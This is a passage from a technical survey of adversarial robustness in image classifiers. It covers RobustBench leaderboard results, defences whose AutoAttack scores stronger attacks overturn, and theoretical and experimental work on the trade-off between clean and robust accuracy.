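| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | 66.10% |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% | 63.35% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 73.71% |

(The years are those of the listed conference or preprint, so Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper counts as 2018. The 53.08% is for a budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255.)

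Robust accuracy improved by almost 30 points in six years, and almost 22 of those came in the first two years. AutoAttack tested both the old and new models, so the rise doesn't come from a change of test. The best model of 2022 scored lower than the best of 2021. The 2024 leader still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack.

From 2021 on, the best models in the last column trained on between one million and 300 million artificial images, which RobustBench doesn't count as extra data. A later section covers how much these images helped.

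### The leaders in 2026

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogued all 186 robust models on the four main tracks and ranked them by AutoAttack score. The top model on every track used MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a network after adversarial training. The ranking changes if we instead use the best-known scores, which Croce and colleagues also publish for their model library.

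| Track | Highest AutoAttack score (clean accuracy) | Best-known score of the same model | Leader by best-known score (clean accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 75.28% (93.60%) | 73.10% | 73.71% (93.68%) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 87.28% (95.51%) | 84.33% | 84.97% (95.54%) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 44.78% (75.13%) | 42.25% | 42.66% (75.22%) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 62.12% (78.80%) | 58.92% | 59.68% (78.62%) |

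MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal features around their average. Where it removes a variation, its output is constant, so its gradient is zero. On the two CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks, the lower scores came from combining AutoAttack's gradient attack with BPDA, which gets around these zero gradients. Neither of the two MeanSparse models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard has the reliability mark.

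MeanSparse may even make a network less robust. The current CIFAR-10 leader is the original version of one MeanSparse model, and it scores 0.6 points higher than that model. The other CIFAR-10 MeanSparse model fell from 72.08% under AutoAttack to 68.94% under stronger attacks, below its original network's 71.07%. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the MeanSparse model scores 42.25% and the original 42.66%. A paper that quotes only the AutoAttack column would report four records that stronger attacks have overturned.

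Some of the leads are tiny. The top two ImageNet models in the library score 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images out of 5,000.

The newest model in Bunzel's catalogue dates from 2024, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to work from 2025 and 2026. Developers can also publish a robust model without submitting it to RobustBench, so a model's absence doesn't indicate how good it is. The figures above are therefore the best scores on RobustBench, but not necessarily the best published.

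### Over-fitting to one attack

When every defence faces the same test, developers may end up with methods that resist that test better than they resist other attacks. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has ten outputs, one for each class, but the defences they studied have twenty, because each class also gets a "dummy" partner. Training pushes ordinary pictures of cats towards "cat" and attacked ones towards "dummy cat". If "dummy cat" scores highest, the classifier answers "cat".

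AutoAttack tries to make some other label score higher than the correct one. Suppose a picture starts with these scores, and an attack changes them as follows:

| Label | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 3 |
| Dummy cat | 2 | 6 |
| Dog | 3 | 4 |

The attack has achieved its objective, since "cat" no longer has the highest score. But the classifier still answers "cat", because "dummy cat" is now on top. To cause an error, an attack has to get a different real class, or that class's dummy, above both "cat" and "dummy cat". In symbols, with K real classes and the dummy of class y numbered y + K, it needs:

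max( z_y, z_{y+K} ) < max over all other labels i of zᵢ

Yu and colleagues built an attack that lowers the scores of the correct class and its dummy class together, adjusting the weight on each as it runs. Their attack reduced the robust accuracy of a leading dummy-class defence to 29.52%, from 58.61% under AutoAttack. A version of the defence based on adversarial training with PGD had a robust accuracy of 56.80% under AutoAttack, 35.60% after 100 steps of the new attack, and 26.42% when they used 1,000 steps and also targeted particular wrong labels.

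A network with dummy classes doesn't seem to break any of RobustBench's three rules, because it has usable gradients, gives the same answer every time and doesn't solve an optimization problem for each image. So the rules alone would not have kept an inflated score off the leaderboard. Yu and colleagues describe the defences as deliberately exploiting AutoAttack's objective, but their experiments can't show whether the developers intended this.

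RobustBench's maintainers invite adaptive attacks, especially where the flag suggests a problem, to keep new defences from adapting too closely to AutoAttack. They regard the two kinds of attack as complementary and publish the lowest score from either. Without this policy, MeanSparse models would still lead all four tracks.

We can get some idea of how often AutoAttack is badly wrong by comparing the two columns of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard. Other attacks have lowered 16 of the 98 scores:

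| Drop below the AutoAttack score | Models |
|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| Up to 0.4 points | 12 |
| 2 to 4 points | 2 |
| 7 to 12 points | 2 |

The four large drops are for the two MeanSparse models, the model with the neural ODE block, and the k-winners-take-all model. All four have an unusual component. AutoAttack may well be accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks but less reliable for networks with such components.

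Agreement between the two columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because the leaderboard doesn't record failed attacks. Someone may have tried hard to lower the score and failed, or nobody may have tried. Experts are also more likely to attack a model near the top or one with a suspicious design. The score of Mądry and colleagues' model has changed little after years of attacks, but a model in the middle of the table may have been tested only with AutoAttack.

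There is less evidence of over-fitting to the test images themselves. Croce and colleagues attacked the listed models on other datasets of similar images, using the same budget. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 generally had higher robust accuracy on those datasets too.

### Other budgets, norms and kinds of change

RobustBench tests models under the threat model their developers trained them for, with one norm and one budget per track. The main rankings therefore don't show how a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks would do against ℓ2 attacks, or how quickly its accuracy falls as the budget grows. Two models with the same score at 8/255 may have very different scores at 12/255, and accuracy can fall as steeply as it did for Durgule's small clothing classifier.

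A fixed budget also puts some methods at a disadvantage. MMA training is meant to let the level of robustness vary from image to image, instead of using one distance for all of them. Its model scores 41.44% and ranks 84th on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard. Other entries are designed for a small network or fast training. Croce and colleagues advise readers to consider such aims when comparing methods.

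RobustBench has separate tracks for common corruptions such as fog. There is no attacker in these tests. The score is simply the average accuracy over many kinds and strengths of corruption. The CIFAR-10 figures that Croce and colleagues publish include a standard model and two models that come from the same paper on adversarial training:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on corrupted images |
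|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.78% | 73.46% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 92.23% | 82.82% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 95.74% | 88.23% |

Both robust models do much better than the standard one, but they are also larger and were trained on extra photographs, so adversarial training may not explain all of the improvement. The ℓ2 model does better than the ℓ∞ model. The ℓ∞ ranking is of little help to someone who cares mainly about damaged or noisy pictures. The best models on the corruption track score higher than both, at up to 92.78%.

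Some individual results are also much worse than the average. On 1,000 pictures with the heaviest fog, Croce and colleagues found that the standard model was 74.4% accurate, while three models with ℓ∞ adversarial training scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. The model that scored 31.1% has a robust accuracy of 59.53% at 8/255, the highest of the three. Fog changes pixel values by far more than 8 levels, so resistance to small changes doesn't guarantee accuracy in fog, but it is still striking that these models do so much worse than one with no robustness.

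On ImageNet, an adversarially trained network scores 36.09% on corrupted images, lower than a standard ResNet-50's 39.48%, so the gain on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to every data set and model.

Robustness also varies between image classes. Croce and colleagues found that models trained against ℓ∞ attacks had much lower accuracy under attack on deer than on most other CIFAR-10 classes. Models trained against ℓ2 attacks didn't have this problem. More robust models generally had smaller relative differences between classes, but there were exceptions. MART, a variant of adversarial training, had noticeably larger differences than other methods with a similar overall score of around 57%.

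## Mathematical results on the trade-off

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and three different claims could explain why:

1. No classifier is both accurate and robust on the task.
2. Such a classifier exists, but nobody can learn it from the available data.
3. The data are sufficient, but present training methods don't find it.

The loss would be permanent only under the first claim. More images would remove it under the second, and better networks or algorithms would remove it under the third. Researchers have proved versions of these claims for artificial tasks whose statistical rules they chose. Nobody knows the rules that produce real photographs, so each theorem applies to image classifiers only as far as photographs meet its assumptions.

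### A task with no accurate and robust classifier

The best-known case for the first claim comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each example in their task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

xᵢ = ηy + noise, for i = 2 to d + 1

Each feature has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first feature is strong, and the others are weak because η is small.

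With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of the strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature does so only 51.2% of the time. Averaging the 10,000 weak features leaves the mean at 0.03y but shrinks the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only this average therefore has higher clean accuracy than one that uses only the strong feature.

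An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature, which moves the means from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class, and their average has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The same budget is far too small to change the sign of the strong feature, whose values are 1 and −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every accurate classifier has this weakness, whatever its form. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and ε is at least 2η, then:

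robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

For p = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%, the limit is 0.01 × 19, or 19%. The reasoning is easiest to follow with these numbers. In 5% of clean examples, the strong feature has the wrong sign and conflicts with the weak ones. A classifier that is wrong on at most 1% of all examples has to side with the weak features in at least four fifths of these conflicts. The attack reverses the weak features and so creates the same kind of conflict in the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart. It sides with the weak features at least four fifths of the time again, and this time it is wrong. That leaves at most 0.95 × 1/5 = 19%. (In the other 5% of attacked examples, every kind of evidence points to the wrong label, and the full proof shows that they can't raise the limit.)

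The limit on robust accuracy rises to 76% at a clean accuracy of 96%, and to 95% at a clean accuracy of 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this last limit. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, with slightly larger weak features, standard training of a linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both. More data wouldn't remove the trade-off, because it comes from the task itself.

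The theorem matters for photographs only if the evidence that survives an attack is wrong fairly often and the attack can make all the rest of the evidence look like that of another class. People can still label most pictures after a change of 8/255, so for them the surviving evidence is nearly always enough. If p were 0.999, the theorem would put no limit on the robust accuracy of a classifier with 99% clean accuracy.

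Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may depend on such features and lose accuracy without them, which is a version of the third claim. Their experiments with a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s give this second reply some support. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that were barely related to the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose relation to the label fell below a threshold. When they trained a standard model on only the most informative pixels and then added the others, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

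### Unequal noise

The conflict can also arise without a feature that is sometimes wrong. Suppose two classes are Gaussian clouds centred on μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how noisy the features are. The most accurate classifier on clean data is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ. If the features are independent, each weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the weights that are best under an ℓ2 attack:

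w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ × ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = the budget

Here I is the identity matrix, so the formula adds the same amount τ to every variance. Features with little noise lose most of their weight. For example, take one feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and another with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. They are equally informative on clean data. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, τ is about 0.3, and the two sets of weights perform as follows:

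| Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best on clean data: 2 and 20 | 99.8% | 23% |
| Best under attack: 1.54 and 0.65 | 98.1% | 94% |

The attacker can cancel the second feature because its mean is smaller than the budget. If both features had the same noise, adding τ would shrink both weights by the same factor, and the same classifier would be best for both ordinary and robust accuracy. The trade-off in Gaussian tasks of this kind therefore depends on unequal noise, and even unlimited data would not remove it.

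Kumano's main result is about transformers, networks that process a whole sequence of inputs together. The network gets some labelled clean examples and one unlabelled example that may have been attacked, and has to label that example without changing its weights. Kumano proved that a single adversarially trained transformer can approach the lowest possible robust error on new tasks of this Gaussian kind. The excess error of the best such network falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of clean examples. A transformer with standard training can't reach the lowest robust error even with unlimited data.

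The proof covers a simplified linear transformer with enough layers, an attack smaller than the length of μ, and tasks that differ only by a rotation. Photographs don't form Gaussian clouds, and kinds of photograph differ by more than a rotation. So the result is good evidence that robustness can carry over between related tasks, but it can't be used to estimate the accuracy lost on ImageNet.

### Natural error and boundary error

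Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts. When an image counts as a robust error, either the classifier is already wrong on the unaltered image, or it is right there but the image lies close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push it across. No image belongs to both groups, so:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

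Natural error is one minus clean accuracy. For example, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and an accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack. Its natural error is therefore 12.86%, and its boundary error is at least 43.10%.

The equation holds for every classifier and data set, but it doesn't imply a trade-off, since both parts could be zero. Zhang and colleagues show that the two parts can conflict, using a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, with labels that alternate between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. Every point is then within ε of a stripe with the other label.

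| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes exactly | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In one example, the classifier with the lowest robust error ignores its input. This happens only because a permitted perturbation can change the true label, and researchers choose perturbation limits for images to prevent that. The example proves that a trade-off is possible, but it is a poor guide to photographs with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

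The split also led to a training method, TRADES. Errors are simple counts, which have no useful gradient, so the method replaces each count with a smooth loss φ. In the two-class case, the sign of the score f(x) is the predicted label, and training solves:

min over f of E( φ( f(x) y ) + max over x′ of φ( f(x) f(x′)/λ ) )

Here x′ ranges over the permitted versions of x. The first term is small when the score has the right sign. The second term is small when every permitted version gets a score with the same sign as the original, whether or not that sign matches the correct label. A smaller λ puts more weight on the second term. In the stripe example, a very large λ leads to the classifier that follows the stripes, and a very small λ leads to the one that always answers "positive". Later papers usually multiply the second term by β instead, so a larger β puts more weight on robustness.

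Zhang and colleagues proved that the two terms, after a transformation of the first, give an upper limit on how far robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. The theorem requires no assumptions about the data and only mild conditions on φ, which common losses such as the logistic loss meet, so it applies to two-class image problems. However, it guarantees only that a low value of the objective means a low robust error. It does not establish whether any network can reach a low value on photographs.

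### Distances between classes in real images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue against the first claim with measurements of real data. They call a data set r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. They searched four data sets for the closest pairs of images from different classes under the ℓ∞ norm. The four included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "bird".

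| Data set | Closest pair of training images in different classes | Closest test and training images in different classes | Attack budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

(Yang and colleagues left out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images from the last two sets.)

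All the distances are greater than 2ε, so no two images from different classes can be turned into the same image within the budget. This also holds at the larger budgets common elsewhere, 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for ImageNet.

Yang and colleagues proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists for any r-separated task, meaning one where possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier picks the class that contains the possible image nearest to the input. An unaltered image of a cat is at distance 0 from the class "cat" and at least 2r from every other class. Changing the image by less than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the distance to "cat" stays below r and the others stay above it. For CIFAR-10, the measured distances give r = 0.106, or about 27 levels out of 255, which is more than three times the usual limit on perturbations.

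If photographs are separated in this way, they don't meet the assumptions of the Tsipras task. In that task, the classes overlap because the Gaussian noise is unbounded, and the attack must be at least as large as the distance between the means of the weak features. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

The measurements support this less strongly than they seem to. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a cat picture and a dog picture count as far apart if a single pixel value differs a lot. The classifier in the proof is also defined using every possible picture of a cat. With only the training pictures, a test cat may be 0.22 or more from every training dog and still be even further from every training cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers all possible images, while they measured only those in the data sets. They argue that close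 pairs from different classes are at least too rare to appear in the data sets, and as a proof of concept they built neural networks that were both accurate and robust on some of them. This is good evidence that the benchmark images do not force a trade-off, but weaker evidence about new photographs.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, object that some images have no certain label. A photograph of an animal from behind may show a cat or a dog, so even the best classifier will sometimes be wrong. This unavoidable error is called the Bayes error. Requiring a classifier to give the same answer for all images near a given one blurs the classes together and increases the error. Zhang and Sun estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49%. The best published figure they cite is 62.84%.

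The limit on robust accuracy doesn't depend on the classifier, so it should apply to adversarially trained networks too. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench still classifies 73.71% of images correctly under every attack tried so far at 8/255. Testing with attacks can overestimate robustness, so this result doesn't refute the limit, but it makes an estimate as low as 67.49% hard to believe. The argument also depends on uncertain labels or classes that lie close together. If every label is certain and the classes are more than 2ε apart, blurring them by ε doesn't make them overlap.

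A third approach allows overlapping classes and asks how far adversarial training moves the decision boundary. In October 2026, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compared the boundary that is best for clean accuracy with the one that is best under attack. Within any bounded region, the greatest distance between the two is:

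- at most a constant times √ε if the clean boundary may have corners
- at most a constant times ε if it is smooth

The theorem covers two-class tasks and lets the classifier be any region of the input space, however complicated. It also requires both class densities to be continuous and to cross at a clear angle at the boundary. This rules out the Tsipras task, whose strong feature takes only two values. (Morris and colleagues describe the Tsipras theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers all classifiers.)

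For photographs, the guarantee is too loose to use. In the smooth case, the constant typically grows in proportion to d, the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, the limit on the boundary's movement is about 96 times a further unknown constant, while pixel values only run from 0 to 1. The version for finite data needs at least about ε to the power −1.5d examples, a number with more than 6,900 digits. Even a small movement of the boundary can greatly reduce clean accuracy if many images lie near it. The theorem does establish that, for smooth enough tasks, the conflict steadily decreases as ε does.

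### The definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the loss that adversarial training minimises. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of each label for picture x, let q(y|x) be the model's probability, and let D measure the difference between two sets of probabilities. Adversarial training in effect minimises the first of these quantities, and Pang and colleagues propose the second, called SCORE:

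usual robust error = E( max over x′ of D( p(y|x), q(y|x′) ) )

SCORE = E( max over x′ of D( p(y|x′), q(y|x′) ) )

Suppose a picture has a 90% chance of being a cat, and a permitted change lowers the chance to 80%. A model that outputs 80% for the changed picture is correct, but the usual definition of robust error penalises it for not outputting 90%. A model that outputs the true probability for every picture therefore has a positive robust error, and a model with smoother, less accurate probabilities may have a lower one. Under SCORE, the true probabilities give an error of zero.

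Nobody can calculate SCORE directly for photographs, because p is unknown. But if D is a true distance, the triangle inequality ties the two errors together:

|usual error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual error + C

C is the average, over all pictures, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering the usual error helps at first, because the right-hand limit falls with it. Once the usual error drops below C, the left-hand limit rises, and further training makes the model too smooth. In a one-dimensional example where C was about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when the usual error reached C.

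The new definition leaves measured robust accuracy unchanged, because that measure uses only the most likely label, and Pang and colleagues assume that no permitted change to a picture alters which label is most likely. This is reasonable at small budgets, but it already assumes much of what the first claim denies. Their argument is therefore better evidence for the third claim, that the training objective causes part of the loss in accuracy. A later section looks at pictures whose label does change.

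A small experiment supports this reading. Pang and colleagues replaced the usual measure of difference in TRADES with squared error and capped the loss. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.47% to 83.75%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose slightly, from 49.14% to 49.57%. In ordinary adversarial training, the same changes raised clean accuracy by only about 0.3 points. Most of the trade-off remained, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of training data can cause a trade-off even under their definition.

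### Too few training images

Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it may take far more examples than learning an ordinary one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred on θ and −θ. The length of θ is √d, and the noise σ in each feature is a small constant times d to the power ¼.

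A single labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights w. On a new example, the signal contributes about d to the score, while the random part is typically σ²√d, a small fraction of d.

An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one training example, the weights are mostly noise of size σ, so the attack lowers the score by roughly εσd. This exceeds the signal once ε is greater than about 1/σ. Averaging n training examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n and weakens the attack by the same factor. The number of examples needed therefore grows with ε²σ², which here is proportional to ε²√d.

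No other learning method can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any method has an expected robust error of almost 50%, about the same as always giving the same answer. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs roughly √d times as many examples as standard learning, where √d is 55 for CIFAR-10 images and 388 for 224-by-224 colour photographs. These numbers don't predict the gap for real images, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified and pixels in photographs are neither independent nor Gaussian.

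The number of examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second task, every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and still needs only one example. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, which may explain why robustness is so much easier to achieve on them than on CIFAR-10 pictures, where such rounding doesn't work.

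Schmidt's theorem explains low robust accuracy but not the fall in clean accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* how training on extra, correctly labelled examples can cause that fall. They study linear regression without noise, where the true rule is linear and has no error on clean or attacked inputs. The learner has more weights than examples, so many rules fit the data perfectly, and it picks the one with the smallest weights.

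Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 5), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with a target of 5. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit, (0, 0, 5), so its first weight is wrong by 1. Suppose the input (1, 1, 0) is then added, with its correct target of 1, to represent an attacked copy. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 5). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by ½.

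The effect on error depends on the variance of each feature. If the second feature has seven times the variance of the first, the average squared error on new inputs doubles, from 1 to (1 + 7)/4 = 2. The error rises because the learner is biased toward small weights, even though the extra example is correct.

Raghunathan and colleagues also list conditions under which extra examples never raise the clean error. This holds, for example, when all the features are independent and have the same variance, or when the examples cover every direction, so that only one model fits them. In this setting, the trade-off disappears with enough data.

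They also prove that robust self-training, which uses a standard model's predictions on unlabelled inputs to guide the robust model, removes the trade-off in this linear setting. Like the linear model, large networks can fit their training data in many ways. But they aren't linear, and how training an image network selects among those fits is much less well understood than a preference for small weights.

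### Classifiers that are too simple

Current methods may also fail because they search among classifiers that are too simple. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) assumes that robust image classifiers exist, since people appear to classify images robustly, and constructs two tasks in which only complex classifiers can be robust.

In the first task, each of n features equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. When n is large, the sign of their sum is almost always the right label. With ε = 0.5, though, an attacker can shift the sum by n/2, while its mean is only n/50 from zero. Every linear classifier has a substantial robust error on this task. For linear classifiers that give each feature a weight of 0 or 1, Nakkiran proved a direct trade-off: using more features raises clean accuracy but also gives the attacker more to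 change. A classifier that rounds each feature to 1 or −1 before adding avoids this trade-off.

The second task has no easy remedy. Each input is a string z of n zeros and ones, together with one extra feature equal to ε × g(z), and the label is g(z). Any algorithm that computes g needs time that grows exponentially with n. A standard classifier uses only the extra feature and is always right. An attacker can erase this feature, which Nakkiran describes as "easy but fragile", so a robust classifier has to compute g from z.

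Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but suggests that a function too hard for networks of a given size would have the same effect. No one knows whether photographs contain one. The first task doesn't apply directly to modern image networks because they are far more complex than linear classifiers.

### Evidence from the training images

Yang and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on training and test images. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified about 93% of the training images under a ten-step PGD attack, but only 43.51% of the test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.84% on the training images and 83.51% on the test images, compared with 93.81% on the test images for a standard network.

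The network was therefore complex enough to be both accurate and robust on 50,000 photographs. This counts against the idea that those photographs conflict with one another and against the simplest version of the capacity argument, although a classifier that also works on new images might need to be more complex. The failure to carry over to new images is consistent with both the second and third claims.

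Some of the failure comes from the training method. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, to a TRADES network raised its robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and its clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%, without new images. This gain closes only a small part of the gap, and robust accuracy was measured with an attack weaker than AutoAttack.

Varying the amount of training data tests the first claim more directly, since that claim predicts a loss that persists however many images are available. The measurements seem to disagree. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but lowered it on the full training sets. The two studies used different perturbation budgets and networks,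 and both used finite training sets, so neither trend settles whether the loss would reach zero with unlimited data.

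## Training experiments on the trade-off

The proofs leave three possible explanations for the loss of clean accuracy: the task itself, a shortage of data, or the training methods. Researchers can test the last two by changing one factor, such as the size of the network or the number of images, and retraining the network.

### Network size

Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one with layers about ten times as wide as the other's. They trained each network twice from scratch, once on ordinary images and once against seven-step PGD at 8/255.

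| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Standard | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Standard | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Wide | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 in the wide one. The extra width added only 2.1 points of robust accuracy, so its main effect was to recover clean accuracy.

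Mądry and colleagues explain this geometrically. A simple boundary may be enough to separate the training images of two classes, but a robust network must also keep that boundary out of the box of permitted changes around each image. This requires a boundary with more bends, and so a more complex network. In their MNIST experiments, they started with a tiny network (two filters in the first layer and four in the second) and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify digits accurately with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD, they gave every digit the same label.

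These results support the third explanation, since the larger network lost less ordinary accuracy on the same images. But the experiments compared only two network sizes on CIFAR-10, so they can't show at what network size the drop in accuracy would stop shrinking.

### The training budget and the TRADES weight

The trade-off also depends on the strength of the training attack. With their *Robustness* software library (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues released four versions of one CIFAR-10 network, each trained with a different ℓ2 budget. The table shows each version's accuracy under PGD.

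| Training budget | Clean | Attack at 0.25 | Attack at 0.5 | Attack at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.25% | 8.66% | 0.28% | 0.00% |
| 0.25 | 92.77% | 81.21% | 62.30% | 21.18% |
| 0.5 | 90.83% | 82.34% | 70.17% | 40.47% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | 75.53% | 68.63% | 52.72% |

Raising the training budget from 0 to 0.25 lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raises accuracy at an attack budget of 0.5 by 62 points. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 9.2 points and slightly lowers accuracy at an attack budget of 0.5, improving it only against larger attacks. The trade-off therefore depends heavily on the training budget, and training against a much larger budget than necessary can lower both clean and robust accuracy.

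TRADES has a weight, β, for the same purpose. In the original experiments on CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%.

The trade-off looks very different with far more training images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer on the CIFAR-10 images and 50 million generated ones. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other.

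| Weight β | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Clean accuracy falls by more than two points across this range, while robust accuracy barely rises. Above β = 3, both get worse. Robust accuracy must eventually drop as the weight decreases, but Wu and colleagues didn't test weights below 2. The trade-off may therefore begin at a lower weight when data are plentiful.

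### Robust over-fitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that long training harms adversarially trained networks, although it rarely harms an ordinary image network's accuracy on new images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues. After 100 passes through the images, they cut the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update), and accuracy on test images attacked with ten-step PGD soon reached 56.8%. With further training, the network kept improving on attacked training images, but its accuracy on the attacked test images fell to 48.6%.

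The same thing happened on every data set they tried:

| Data set and ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

(The final ImageNet figure is an average over five passes that varied a lot.)

Early stopping prevents most of this damage. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and kept the version of the network that did best on them under attack. For a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, that version scored 53.1% on the test set under attack, compared with 53.3% for the best version at any point in training. Penalties on large weights, masking parts of each picture and blending pictures together did no better than early stopping. Larger networks also over-fitted, although their best scores were higher.

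A training method can appear better than another merely because its training stopped at a better time. TRADES had a published accuracy of 56.6% under 20-step PGD, which looked like a large advance on ordinary adversarial training. With the same network and attack settings, Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from ordinary adversarial training by stopping early. TRADES also overfitted. In their rerun, its robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and then fell to 49.4%.

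### Robust and non-robust features

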